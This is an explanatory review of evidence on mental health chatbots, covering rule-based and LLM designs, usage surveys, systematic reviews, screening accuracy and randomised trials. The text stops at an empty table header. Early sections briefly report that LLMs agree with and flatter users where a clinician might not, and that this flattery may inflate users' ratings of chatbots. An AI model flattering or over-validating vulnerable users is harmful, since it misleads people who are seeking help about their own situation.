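# Conversational AI in mental healthcare: clinical evidence, handling of risk, and the distance between simulated therapy and real care

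## What are mental health chatbots, and what would show that one works?

A mental health chatbot is a program that people talk to, by text or speech, about depression, anxiety, loneliness or more severe illness. Some are apps that clinicians and companies made for this purpose, usually around exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment in which patients learn to notice and test the thoughts that keep them low or afraid. Others are general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. OpenAI did not design it to treat anyone, but many people now discuss problems with it that they might otherwise take to a counsellor.

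### Scripts, stored answers and free generation

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces mental health chatbots back to the first chatbot, ELIZA. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed it in 1966 to imitate a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats patients' own words to keep them talking. The program searched each typed sentence for a keyword and inserted it into a ready-made reply. In an example from *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a user mentions issues with their mother and the program asks them to say more about their mother. The program had no representation of what a mother is, yet users found it comforting and empathetic, which surprised Weizenbaum. A user's sense of being understood is therefore weak evidence about what a program does.

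Later mental health chatbots stayed fairly close to this design for decades. In a rule-based system, developers write every reply in advance, along with the conditions that trigger it. For example, if the user picks "I can't sleep", the system shows a sleep exercise. Woebot, which dates from 2017, and the early Wysa worked largely this way. A retrieval-based system also uses prepared replies, but it returns the one that most closely matches what the user types. In both designs, a clinician can read every reply a patient could see, perhaps five hundred in a few days, and the replies stay the same afterwards. But relying on prepared replies makes both designs inflexible. Bucher (2025), in *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, notes that fixed rules restrict what users can say, and that many people abandon self-guided apps early.

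A large language model (LLM) composes each reply one word or piece of a word at a time, based on the conversation so far and on patterns it learned from large amounts of text. The same sentence may get different answers, even when the same person types it twice. Developers cannot read every possible reply in advance, so they can only test a sample. If they run 1,000 test conversations and find no dangerous reply, statistically the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 dangerous conversations in a million. Even that limit holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones.

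In exchange, developers get a program that can respond to the particulars of someone's life. But LLMs also have two well-known faults. They sometimes state falsehoods confidently (hallucination), and they tend to agree with and validate the user where a clinician might not (sycophancy).

Many products now mix the designs. A generative version of Woebot, described by Olisaeloka and colleagues, first searched a curated library for an answer and used the LLM only where the library fell short. Wysa runs generative AI inside a framework of fixed rules, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. The paper also reports that the Woebot app closed in 2025 and treats the closure as a sign of the wider move to LLMs. So a buyer who knows only that a product "uses an LLM" knows little about how much of its text nobody has read beforehand.

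### What the chatbot is for

Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, sort chatbots by their makers' intent as well as by architecture. Purpose-built chatbots, such as Woebot, Wysa, Therabot, Limbic Care and Ash, are built mainly to offer mental health support. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will discuss almost anything. Companion chatbots, of which Replika is the best known, are designed to form a lasting relationship with the user.

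Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, warn against applying evidence about one of these categories to another. They give the example of a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a few of whom said that it had interrupted suicidal thoughts. That finding concerns one companion product, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about ChatGPT.

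The warning matters in practice because the products researchers study most are not the ones people mostly use. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) questioned 349 Belgians who had used a chatbot for that purpose. Of these, 70 of the 73 students and 239 of the 276 members of the public named ChatGPT among the chatbots they used. Very few named purpose-built apps.

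### Why people turn to them, and how many do

Mental health treatment is scarce almost everywhere. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that up to 85% of people with a mental disorder get no care in some places, mainly low- and middle-income countries. They attribute this to staff shortages, high costs, distance and stigma. People who do have access often wait a long time for a first appointment.

The reasons users give fit this picture, though speed comes first. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, asked adults who had used AI for physical or mental health information why they did so. Wanting a quick answer was a major reason for 65%, and being more comfortable looking things up in private was one for 36%. About a fifth could not afford to see a provider, and about as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, a share that rose to 38% among users under 30. Of the Belgian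 students, 63% named constant availability and 47% said a chatbot was easier to talk to than a real person. Cost mattered more to former users of Ash, a purpose-built chatbot that has left the market. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, 74% of the 157 respondents who used general-purpose AI for support gave cost as a motive, and 78% gave instant access.

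Many users, though, have somewhere else to go for help. More than half of the Belgian students were in psychological treatment or had been, and five in six of those had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

Estimates of how many people do this vary widely. Four large surveys give the most useful recent figures. Two of them, the KFF poll and a Pew Research Center survey, cover US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the Pew results, and Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* breaks them down by age. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) covers young Americans. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a University of Oxford study of school and college students in England.

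| Survey | Sample | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% (ages 18–29: 28%) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% (ages 18–29: 20%; 65 and over: 2%) |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 US residents aged 12–21, November 2025 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
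| Oxford study, in Dolan | 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11–18, February–May 2025 | Used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |

Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from their wording. KFF's 16% includes people who only looked up symptoms or compared treatments. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns as one would with a companion, the share was 9%, close to Pew's figure for emotional support.

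The gap between the two youth surveys is harder to explain. McBain and colleagues asked the broader question, whether respondents had ever sought advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, while the Oxford team asked about mental health support within a year. The English students were also younger on average, answered at least half a year earlier, and came mainly from Oxfordshire and Liverpool, through schools that local networks had recruited. Neither figure is wrong, but 2.7% should not be read as an estimate for Britain, or 19.2% as a rate of regular use, since fewer than half of the young American users sought advice at least monthly. The American figure seems to be rising, from 13.1% a year earlier, though the question was worded slightly differently then.

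Much higher estimates tend to come from samples that overrepresent users. In the commercial panel in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, for example, about a third of US adults under 50 used AI tools for mental health concerns more than once a week.

### How a trial separates the treatment from everything else

Most people who try a chatbot say it helps. Among the young Americans, 92% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, although McBain and colleagues suspect that the chatbots' flattery partly explains this. Even sincere satisfaction would not show that a chatbot works, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a month later whatever they did.

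A randomised controlled trial addresses this problem by following a second group that does not receive the treatment. In a hypothetical trial of 200 depressed adults, a computer randomly assigns 100 to a chatbot and 100 to a comparison group. If people chose for themselves, those who were more hopeful or less ill might pick the chatbot, and their recovery would seem to be caused by it. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the two groups, including differences nobody thought to measure.

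Both groups start with an average score of 15 on a depression questionnaire, where a higher score is worse. After four weeks, the chatbot group averages 11. The comparison group is on a waitlist, so it gets nothing until the trial ends and then gets the chatbot. Its average falls to 13. The chatbot group improves by 4 points and the waitlist group by 2, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is 2 points.

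Questionnaires have different scales, so researchers convert the result into an effect size, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average). If the groups differ by 2 points and the standard deviation is 5, the effect size is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The margin of error depends on how many people took part. With 100 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 points. With only 10 in each, a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

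A waitlist is also an easy comparison to beat. People on it know they are getting nothing and may put off looking for other help, while the chatbot group gets a daily routine and a reason to expect improvement. An active control gives the comparison group something plausible instead, such as a self-help workbook or another chatbot. An effect size is hard to interpret without knowing what the comparison group received. Suppose a workbook group in the invented trial had dropped to 12. The difference would be 1 point and the effect size 0.2, half of what it was, with no change in the chatbot group's results.

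### When someone is in danger

A group's average can improve while one person in it comes to serious harm, so safety needs its own tests and terms. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan. Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately harming one's own body without intent to die. Clinicians distinguish them because intent affects how urgent the situation is and what help fits, though the same person may experience both. Escalation is the step from the chatbot to human help, which can range from showing a helpline number to alerting a clinician.

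Before a chatbot can escalate, it has to detect the risk, and its accuracy is described by two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged. If 20 of 1,000 users are having suicidal thoughts, a detector that flags 18 of them has a sensitivity of 90%. If it leaves 931 of the other 980 unflagged, its specificity is 95%. Even with these high figures, only about one in four of its 67 alarms is real, and it misses 2 people at risk. Developers can make the detector flag more readily, which will usually catch more of the missed cases but add false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. A needless helpline number is a minor irritation to a user, but 67 calls to an on-duty nurse could swamp a clinic.

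### What a health service would need to know

A health service considering a chatbot for its patients needs to ask whether the chatbot relieves symptoms, whether it responds appropriately when someone is in danger, and whether the tests resemble real use.

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot reduces symptoms, provided that the comparison is fair and the product on offer is still the one tested. They are poorly suited to measuring danger, because the worst events are rare. If a harm affects one user in a thousand, a trial that gives the chatbot to 100 people will record no cases of it about nine times in ten. Researchers therefore also test chatbots on invented patients. They give the chatbot short case descriptions, called vignettes, or have an actor or a second language model play a patient in conversation with it.

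Chatbots therefore also need to be studied in real use, because a vignette is brief and its author has already decided what is wrong with the patient. Three quarters of the Belgian students had been talking to chatbots about their mental health for six months or more, and 63% of the young American users had told nobody they were doing so.

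## How much of the research has tested chatbots on patients?

Only a small part of the research has tested chatbots on patients, and the share is lowest for the LLM chatbots that most people now use. The best evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers search databases with fixed terms and keep every study that meets rules they set beforehand. Those rules largely decide the count, so a percentage from one review does not carry over to another. Hua, Na and colleagues kept 16 of 726 articles in *A scoping review of large language models for generative tasks*. Voultsiou and Moussiades (2026) covered psychiatry, psychology, psychotherapy and clinical workflows in *A Systematic Review of Large Language Models in Mental Health*, and included 205 studies.

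### From bench test to clinical test

In *World Psychiatry*, Hua, Siddals and Ma reviewed 160 studies from 2020 to 2024 on chatbots of every design. They sorted the studies into three tiers: bench testing of whether a system works technically, pilot feasibility testing of whether people will use it, and clinical efficacy testing of whether their symptoms ease.

*Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* (Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without patients, run in Peru for a platform aimed at young adults already in treatment for depression or anxiety. Four members of the research team played three invented users, in English and Spanish, and scored 816 exchanges with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B on eight criteria. GPT-4o did better on five, including clarity and completeness, and the models did not differ on tone,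 accuracy or safety. The team left patients out because a false or harmful reply could have hurt someone. It recommends small studies with patients next, then controlled trials. This order is reasonable, so a young field will naturally have many tests without patients, but they become a problem if the later studies never follow.

Hua and colleagues found that, by the end of 2024, 16% of studies of LLM chatbots had reached the clinical tier and 77% were still in early validation. The clinical share across all chatbot designs was 47%, so it must have been higher for the older designs alone. The clinical tier is a fairly loose standard, since a study qualifies by measuring symptom reduction, which does not guarantee a fair comparison group.

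There is therefore more clinical evidence on rule-based chatbots, which developers are moving away from, than on LLM chatbots. Rule-based chatbots dominated the research until 2023, but LLM chatbots made up 45% of new studies in 2024. The two types can be hard to tell apart because many products marketed as "AI-powered" ran on simple scripts. A good result for a scripted chatbot is weak evidence about how well a program that writes its own replies would work.

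The 16% reported by Hua and colleagues is a share of studies, but it is easily misread as the share of therapy chatbots with clinical backing. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a later review, repeats the figure correctly. The two shares can differ widely. If 4 of 25 published studies of LLM chatbots (16%) measured symptoms, but all 4 tested the same app in a market of 50, only 2% of products would have had a clinical test. The figure also doesn't show whether those tests went well, and it can fall while the evidence improves. If the 4 clinical studies became 8 but the total grew to 80, the share would drop to 10%.

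### General-purpose models in care settings

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Johnson, 2026) covers only studies of general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, without extra training on mental health material. The search covered November 2022 to 16 March 2026. The reviewers screened 15,137 records, and 66 studies qualified.

Johnson's review excluded self-help outside clinical care, such as talking to ChatGPT at home about a bad week, which is how most people in the surveys seem to use it. The review also excluded chatbots with specialised training, so a successful trial of one could not have changed its result.

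Of the 66 studies, 37 used vignettes or simulations. Another 22 were retrospective, meaning researchers ran a model on existing records, such as interview transcripts, clinical notes or discharge summaries. Only 7 were prospective, with new data or live conversations.

Only two of these 7 studies tested something like treatment, in which people used a model for support. Three others concerned training, for example AI feedback on role-plays for people learning suicide prevention, and two concerned screening for depression or tracking it over time. One of the two support studies gave adults with anxiety disorders repeated conversations with GPT-3.5, and the other tested AI-supported journaling. Most of the participants with anxiety said that GPT-3.5 understood their anxiety accurately, and users rated the journaling highly. But both studies relied on users' own reports and had no formal comparison,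 so they cannot show that the chatbot caused any benefit.

Johnson also put three studies in a separate category, patient engagement, in which a model talks directly with people about their mental health or a crisis. All three were simulations. In one, participants acted out psychiatric crises with GPT-3.5 and rated it fairly well overall, though lower in the psychosis scenarios than in those about depression or adjustment disorder. These ratings don't show how someone experiencing psychosis would respond.

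Reviewers often use a scheme called GRADE to rate how much confidence a body of evidence deserves, and they lower the rating when studies are indirect, imprecise or inconsistent. Using GRADE, Johnson rated the certainty of the evidence as low for five of six kinds of task: screening and diagnosis, decision support for clinicians, treatment support, patient education and patient engagement. Johnson rated the sixth, documentation and monitoring, as moderate. In these tasks the model mostly summarises sessions or pulls facts out of notes, and does not talk to the patient. Even this category had no prospective studies, and the finding that GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries about as well as clinicians, and much faster, came from two cases.

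### What a pooled screening result means for a clinic

Johnson also carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Only 8 of the 29 screening studies reported comparable figures. For GPT-4, the pooled sensitivity was 0.83 and specificity was 0.77.

Suppose a clinic uses GPT-4 to screen 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. It catches 83 of them and misses 17. It also wrongly flags 207 (23%) of the 900 healthy people. Staff would have to assess all 290 flagged people to find the 83 (29%) who are ill. Not being flagged is somewhat reassuring, since 17 of the 710 unflagged people, or about 2.4%, are ill, compared with 10% of everyone screened. If only 20 of the 1,000 people were ill, about 7% of the flags would be right.

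GPT-3.5 appears to raise fewer false alarms. Its pooled sensitivity was 0.70 and its specificity 0.96, so in the same clinic it would catch 70 ill people and wrongly flag 36 healthy ones. Of the people it flagged, 66% would be ill. The two sets of estimates come from different mixes of studies, so we can't conclude from them that the older model is the better screener.

These calculations all assume that the clinic gets the average result. The GPT-4 average comes from only four estimates, and the pooled studies varied. They covered depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk. Some checked the model against a questionnaire, others against a psychiatrist's diagnosis, human coding of records or the intended diagnosis of a vignette.

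Johnson gives two ranges for the sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval, 0.38 to 0.97, describes the uncertainty about the average across settings like these. A clinic needs the prediction interval, which estimates where the sensitivity would fall in one new setting. For GPT-4 it runs from 0.02 to 1.00, so in the example the model might catch anywhere from 2 to all 100 of the ill people. The prediction interval for specificity, 0.10 to 0.99, is nearly as wide and corresponds to between 9 and 810 false alarms.

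This interval is wide partly because the studies' results really differ and partly because there are so few studies. The usual formula for a prediction interval multiplies the estimated spread by a factor that falls from about 4.3 with four studies to about 2 with a great many. More studies would narrow the interval, but only down to the true variation between settings. If GPT-4 works well on interview transcripts and badly on childbirth stories, for example, a clinic could not predict from pooled results how well the model would work on its own patients, and would have to test it on them.

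### Who took part, and what researchers measured

Studies of chatbots built for counselling are even further from clinical testing. In *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies, published between January 2020 and May 2025, that developed or tested an LLM chatbot for counselling or supportive conversation. None reported a registered randomised trial or an independent clinical validation in real care.

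Most of the 20 measured language instead. Eleven used automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words or phrases in a chatbot's reply also appear in a reference reply. These scores are inexpensive and repeatable, but they can fail to reflect a sentence's meaning. If the reference is "You are not alone in this" and the chatbot writes "You are alone in this", the reply scores high because every word of it appears in the reference. A kind and sensible answer in different words would score lower.

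Eighteen of the 20 studies also used human evaluation, usually by asking people to rate the replies for qualities such as fluency, empathy and relevance. Several teams used six or eight raters. One study had ten patients and ten professionals judge how useful and humanlike the chatbot seemed.

Although none of these 20 studies is a trial, a randomised trial of Therabot was published in the spring of 2025, within the search period. Cho and colleagues may have missed it because their search required the phrase "large language model" or its abbreviation, while the trial's title refers to a "Generative AI Chatbot".

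That trial does appear in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, which covers 27 studies from 2023 to 2025. Three were randomised controlled trials, 18 had no control group, and 15 had fewer than 50 participants. A single study supplied 15,531 of the more than 22,000 participants. Pooled trials of generative chatbots do show a modest average benefit, again with wide prediction intervals, according to *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*.

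Studies on people are far more common when older designs are included, though the people are often not patients. *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Gong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers evaluate text chatbots of all kinds, using a search from May and June 2024. Users took part in 126 of the 132 studies. The reviewers excluded research on people with severe mental illness or substance use disorders because they judged that such people need professional help rather than a chatbot, so the review cannot show how much research on these groups exists. Johnson included such research and found 5 studies on schizophrenia or psychosis, compared with 19 on depression.

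Most of the samples that Gong and colleagues describe were small. Of the 126 studies that used questionnaires or scales, 87 had fewer than 100 participants and only 4 had more than 1,000. One study had 36,070 participants, about half of the total, which raised the average to 533. Nineteen papers gave a period of use, most commonly two to four weeks, which is long enough to detect an early change in mood but not to see whether it lasts.

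Even the questionnaires limit whom the findings apply to. Gong and colleagues examined 109 scales and found that 67 came from the United States and 30 from Europe, but only one each from China and Japan. Most had not been culturally adapted, so a small change in score among users in Shanghai might partly reflect how they interpret a question written in the United States.

### Which model did they test?

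Readers need to know which model a study tested, because another model may give different advice. The name "ChatGPT" is not enough, since OpenAI has offered many models under it. In the vignette studies that Johnson reviewed, GPT-3.5 tended to give more pessimistic forecasts for people with schizophrenia or depression than newer models or human respondents did. Someone who reads only that "ChatGPT is pessimistic about recovery" cannot tell whether this is true of current models.

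Researchers often don't report which version of a model they tested. The usual source for how often this happens is *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), which covers 137 studies found in an October 2023 search. Only one study fully described the model's version, and 36 reported none of the model's characteristics. No study reported the full technical settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary from one run to the next.

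According to the abstract, 99.3% of the studies used closed-source models and did not give enough information to identify them. In the detailed results, that percentage refers to the use of closed-source models, whose inner workings the company keeps private. The same percentage also applies to missing version information, since 136 of the 137 studies did not report which version of the model they used.

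This figure comes from Huo and colleagues' review of health advice of every kind. Only 7 of their 137 studies were in psychiatry, compared with 55 in surgery, so the figure does not measure how often mental health researchers in particular omit the version. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues have since cited it as evidence of a deficiency in research on mental health chatbots.

The reviews of mental health research suggest that the problem occurs there too, but at a rate below 99.3%. Cho and colleagues identified an underlying model for all 20 chatbots in their review, though sometimes only as "GPT-3" or "GPT-4.0". Johnson recorded only "ChatGPT" where a study gave no version, and found that many studies also described their prompts (the instructions given to the model) incompletely. Without the prompt, another team cannot tell whether a good answer came from the model or from the way the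 researchers asked. Studies are even harder to repeat when the program is unavailable, and 14 of the 20 counselling studies released no code or implementation details.

Reporting may improve. Huo and colleagues intended their findings to inform a checklist called CHART, and Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues used it for their own study, naming both models and publishing the prompt. But even the name "GPT-4o" doesn't identify the exact version tested, because OpenAI updated that model several times without changing its name.

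### Do the reviews lag behind the models?

Reviews lag far behind the technology because researchers need months to test a model and publish the result, and reviewers then need months more. Gong and colleagues finished searching in June 2024 and presented their review 17 months later, in November 2025. The gap was 15 months for Huo and colleagues. Cho and colleagues were quicker. They searched in May 2025 and submitted in July, and the journal accepted the paper in January 2026. Even so, three of the 20 chatbots in their review ran on versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

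| Review | Literature up to | Studies the reviewers kept | Number | Testing on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | June 2024 | Text chatbots of any design, without severe mental illness | 132 | 126 included users |
| Hua and colleagues, *World Psychiatry* | End of 2024 | Mental health chatbots of any design | 160 | 47% in the clinical tier; 16% of LLM studies |
| Cho and colleagues | May 2025 | LLM chatbots for counselling | 20 | No randomised trials |
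| *Barriers and Facilitators* | 2025 | LLM chatbots in mental healthcare | 27 | 3 randomised trials |
| Johnson | March 2026 | General-purpose LLMs in care settings, without extra training | 66 | 7 prospective studies |

Even a review with a recent search can cover mostly older models. Johnson's search ran until March 2026, but the review's pooled screening results cover only GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because no other model had enough comparable studies. Johnson adds that few of the 66 studies tested the most recent models, and the review's examples of recent models are later versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

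The scores in these reviews should therefore be treated as historical results. GPT-4's sensitivity of 0.83 is not an estimate for a current model, which may do much better but may also have new faults. Johnson warns that updated models can bring new risks. Favourable findings need the same caution, so if GPT-4 gave accurate answers about psychosis in 2024, its successor still needs checking.

The findings about research methods hold up better as models improve. A newer model may diagnose a vignette correctly where GPT-3.5 failed, but the vignette still doesn't test how it handles what a real patient might forget, hide or describe badly. The anxiety and journaling studies would still lack a comparison group if they had used a better model. Even a very accurate screener will raise many false alarms where few people are ill.

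But counts of trials go out of date too, and in a field this small that can happen quickly. The 16% figure only covers studies up to the end of 2024, before the Therabot trial, and a few more trials would noticeably change the total of three in *Barriers and Facilitators*. These reviews therefore can't establish that a particular product is still untested. To find out, a health service has to search for the product by name and check which version the researchers used.

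Johnson suggests living reviews, which researchers update with the help of AI as new studies appear. These could remove most of the delay between a study and its review, but would do less to shorten the study itself. If a trial follows each patient for six months, the company may have replaced the model before the last patient finishes.

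## Do chatbots relieve symptoms in randomised trials?

In randomised trials, chatbots relieve depression by a small to moderate amount on average over a few weeks. The evidence on anxiety is weaker, and both results depend heavily on what the comparison group received. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, by Sohn, Ha and colleagues, found 39 trials in a search covering January 2017 to October 2025, though the search was not limited to LLM chatbots.

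Many of the trials use the same two questionnaires, which participants fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 scores depression from 0 to 27 and the GAD-7 scores anxiety from 0 to 21. Higher scores mean more severe symptoms.

### Therabot against a waitlist

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States have been developing the therapy chatbot Therabot since 2019, and published their trial of it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that 106 people got the app and 104 had no access to it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) describes the participants as adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of eating disorders, and the control group as a waitlist. Almost three quarters of the Therabot group were taking no medication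 and having no other therapy.

Users could start conversations with Therabot throughout the eight weeks, but the app prompted them to talk only during the first four. The researchers measured symptoms after four weeks and again after eight. Users spent an average of six hours with the app, which the researchers equate to about eight therapy sessions.

Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31% in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in those at risk of eating disorders. These percentages only compare users with themselves a few weeks earlier. Many would have improved without Therabot, so the percentages don't measure its effect, though news reports often quote them as if they did.

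Xi reports that Therabot users improved more than the waitlist group, so the trial is evidence of some benefit. But Dartmouth's announcement gives no percentages for the waitlist group, so a reader can't work out how much of the 51% fall in depression among Therabot users to attribute to the chatbot. Therabot would account for 31 percentage points if depression in the waitlist group had fallen by 20%, but only 11 if it had fallen by 40%.

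Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compares the results to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. No group in the trial received such therapy, so he is comparing across studies that recruited different people. To support the claim, a trial would have to assign some patients to the chatbot and others to a therapist.

The trial tested Therabot under human supervision. The researchers checked its conversations and stood ready to step in if someone mentioned suicidal thoughts or the program replied badly, which Dartmouth says did not happen often. The trial did not test Therabot as a company might offer it, with nobody watching. Michael Heinz, the first author, concluded that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

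### Limbic Care against a workbook

Limbic Care is an app with an LLM chatbot that guides people through CBT lessons and exercises. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a PDF workbook containing the same lessons and exercises. Some of the researchers work for Limbic, which makes the app.

The researchers recruited 540 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety above a set threshold, and none was seeing a therapist. They excluded heavy drinkers, frequent drug users, people who had recently changed their psychiatric medication, and anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others. They randomly assigned 322 people to the app and 218 to the workbook for six weeks. Dropout was low, with about 83% of each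 group completing the last survey.

The app held people's attention much better. Its users opened it 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes in it, while the workbook group opened the PDF 3.9 times and spent 16 minutes on it. Symptoms, however, improved about equally:

| Average fall over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.97 points | 2.81 points |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.70 points | 3.46 points |

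Depression fell by 3 points in the chatbot group, 0.16 points more than in the workbook group. Without that comparison, the chatbot would have looked successful. Fifteen minutes with a PDF workbook probably had little effect, so much of the fall in both groups may have come with time. Anxiety fell more in the workbook group, but this means little because that group started about a point higher, and the difference disappeared once the team adjusted for this.

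The team points out, more hopefully, that anxiety improved more in users who did more "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explores a problem and suggests exercises to match. But users chose whether to do these sessions, and fewer than a third completed even one. Those who did may have been more motivated, or already recovering. When the researchers compared them with people who had made real use of the workbook, the groups differed significantly in how well they coped with work and daily life, but not in depression or anxiety. Even that difference is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because these groups were no longer formed at random.

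### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared ChatMind, a generative chatbot for solution-focused therapy, with ChatGPT. Solution-focused therapy is a brief treatment in which people identify small steps towards a goal. They chose ChatGPT for the comparison because many people who might use a therapy chatbot already have it on their phones. A third group only filled in questionnaires and got ChatMind afterwards.

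The team enrolled 185 English-speaking adults, of whom 147 gave usable answers at the start: 44 in the ChatMind group, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 in the questionnaire group. Participants did not need a minimum level of symptoms, but people in psychiatric treatment could not take part. The chatbot groups were supposed to have three conversations a week for three weeks. ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o, which OpenAI then offered free up to a message limit.

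Depression scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with questionnaires alone (effect size 0.47), and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (effect size 0.44). Both differences were statistically significant but smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest clinically meaningful change in depression. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale.

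PHQ-9 results were almost the same for the two chatbots, with an effect size of 0.03 in favour of ChatMind. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful difference in either direction, as the 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 0.46 for ChatMind to one of 0.39 for ChatGPT.

Even the benefit over questionnaires alone is statistically weak. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. For ChatMind, the figure was 4.6% after a correction for testing several outcomes. But the team used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, and a two-sided test would roughly double that to 9%. The ChatGPT result came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for testing several outcomes.

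Dropout also makes the results less certain. Of the 147 participants, 55 did not complete the final survey, and those who were more positive about AI at the start were more likely to complete it. Only 17 of the 44 ChatMind users did all their sessions, compared with 38 of the 60 ChatGPT users. The authors suggest that ChatMind's extra sign-up steps and fixed structure put people off.

### Two trials with longer follow-up

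Manuela Angelucci, Raissa Fabregas and Antonia Vazquez spent six months following 1,964 women in Mexico who had at least mild distress. They gave some of the women free access to Mindsurf, a CBT-based app, and the rest were the control group. Zijtregtop, in *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*, reports that mental health improved by about 0.3 standard deviations. The share of women with moderate or worse depression was 12.6 percentage points lower among those offered the app. For anxiety, the difference was 8.7 points.

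It is hard to say how much of this came from the chatbot, since Mindsurf also contains a mood diary, audio exercises and self-assessments. The app also raised the use of psychotherapy by 5 percentage points, so human therapists may have contributed a little. Most women had stopped using the app long before the end, with active use falling from 82% in the first week to 22% at three months. The benefit still persisted, and longer access did not increase it, perhaps because the women had learned what they needed in the first weeks.

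The other long trial found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a US study of 400 people from racial or ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got a generative chatbot for maternal health, and the other half got a children's book every month. After a year, the groups differed by 0.23 points on the PHQ-9 and 0.10 on the GAD-7, both well within the range expected by chance.

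Unlike Therabot's users, these participants did not need to have symptoms to join. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that about 1 in 8 women have depressive symptoms around pregnancy and birth. At that rate, about 25 of the 200 people with the chatbot would have been depressed. If it had lowered their scores by 3 points each and done nothing for anyone else, the group's average would have fallen by less than 0.4 points, which the trial could easily have missed. The result is good evidence against giving a health chatbot to every new parent to prevent distress, but much weaker evidence about treating people who are already depressed.

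### Why the pooled results disagree

Reviews that pool the trials give quite different average effects. For depression, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates an effect size of 0.55. A newer meta-analysis, limited to generative AI and summarised in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026), estimates 0.21. Estimates from three more reviews fall between these: *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025), *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026). In the table, positive figures favour the chatbot, and brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

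| Meta-analysis | Trials | Chatbots | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
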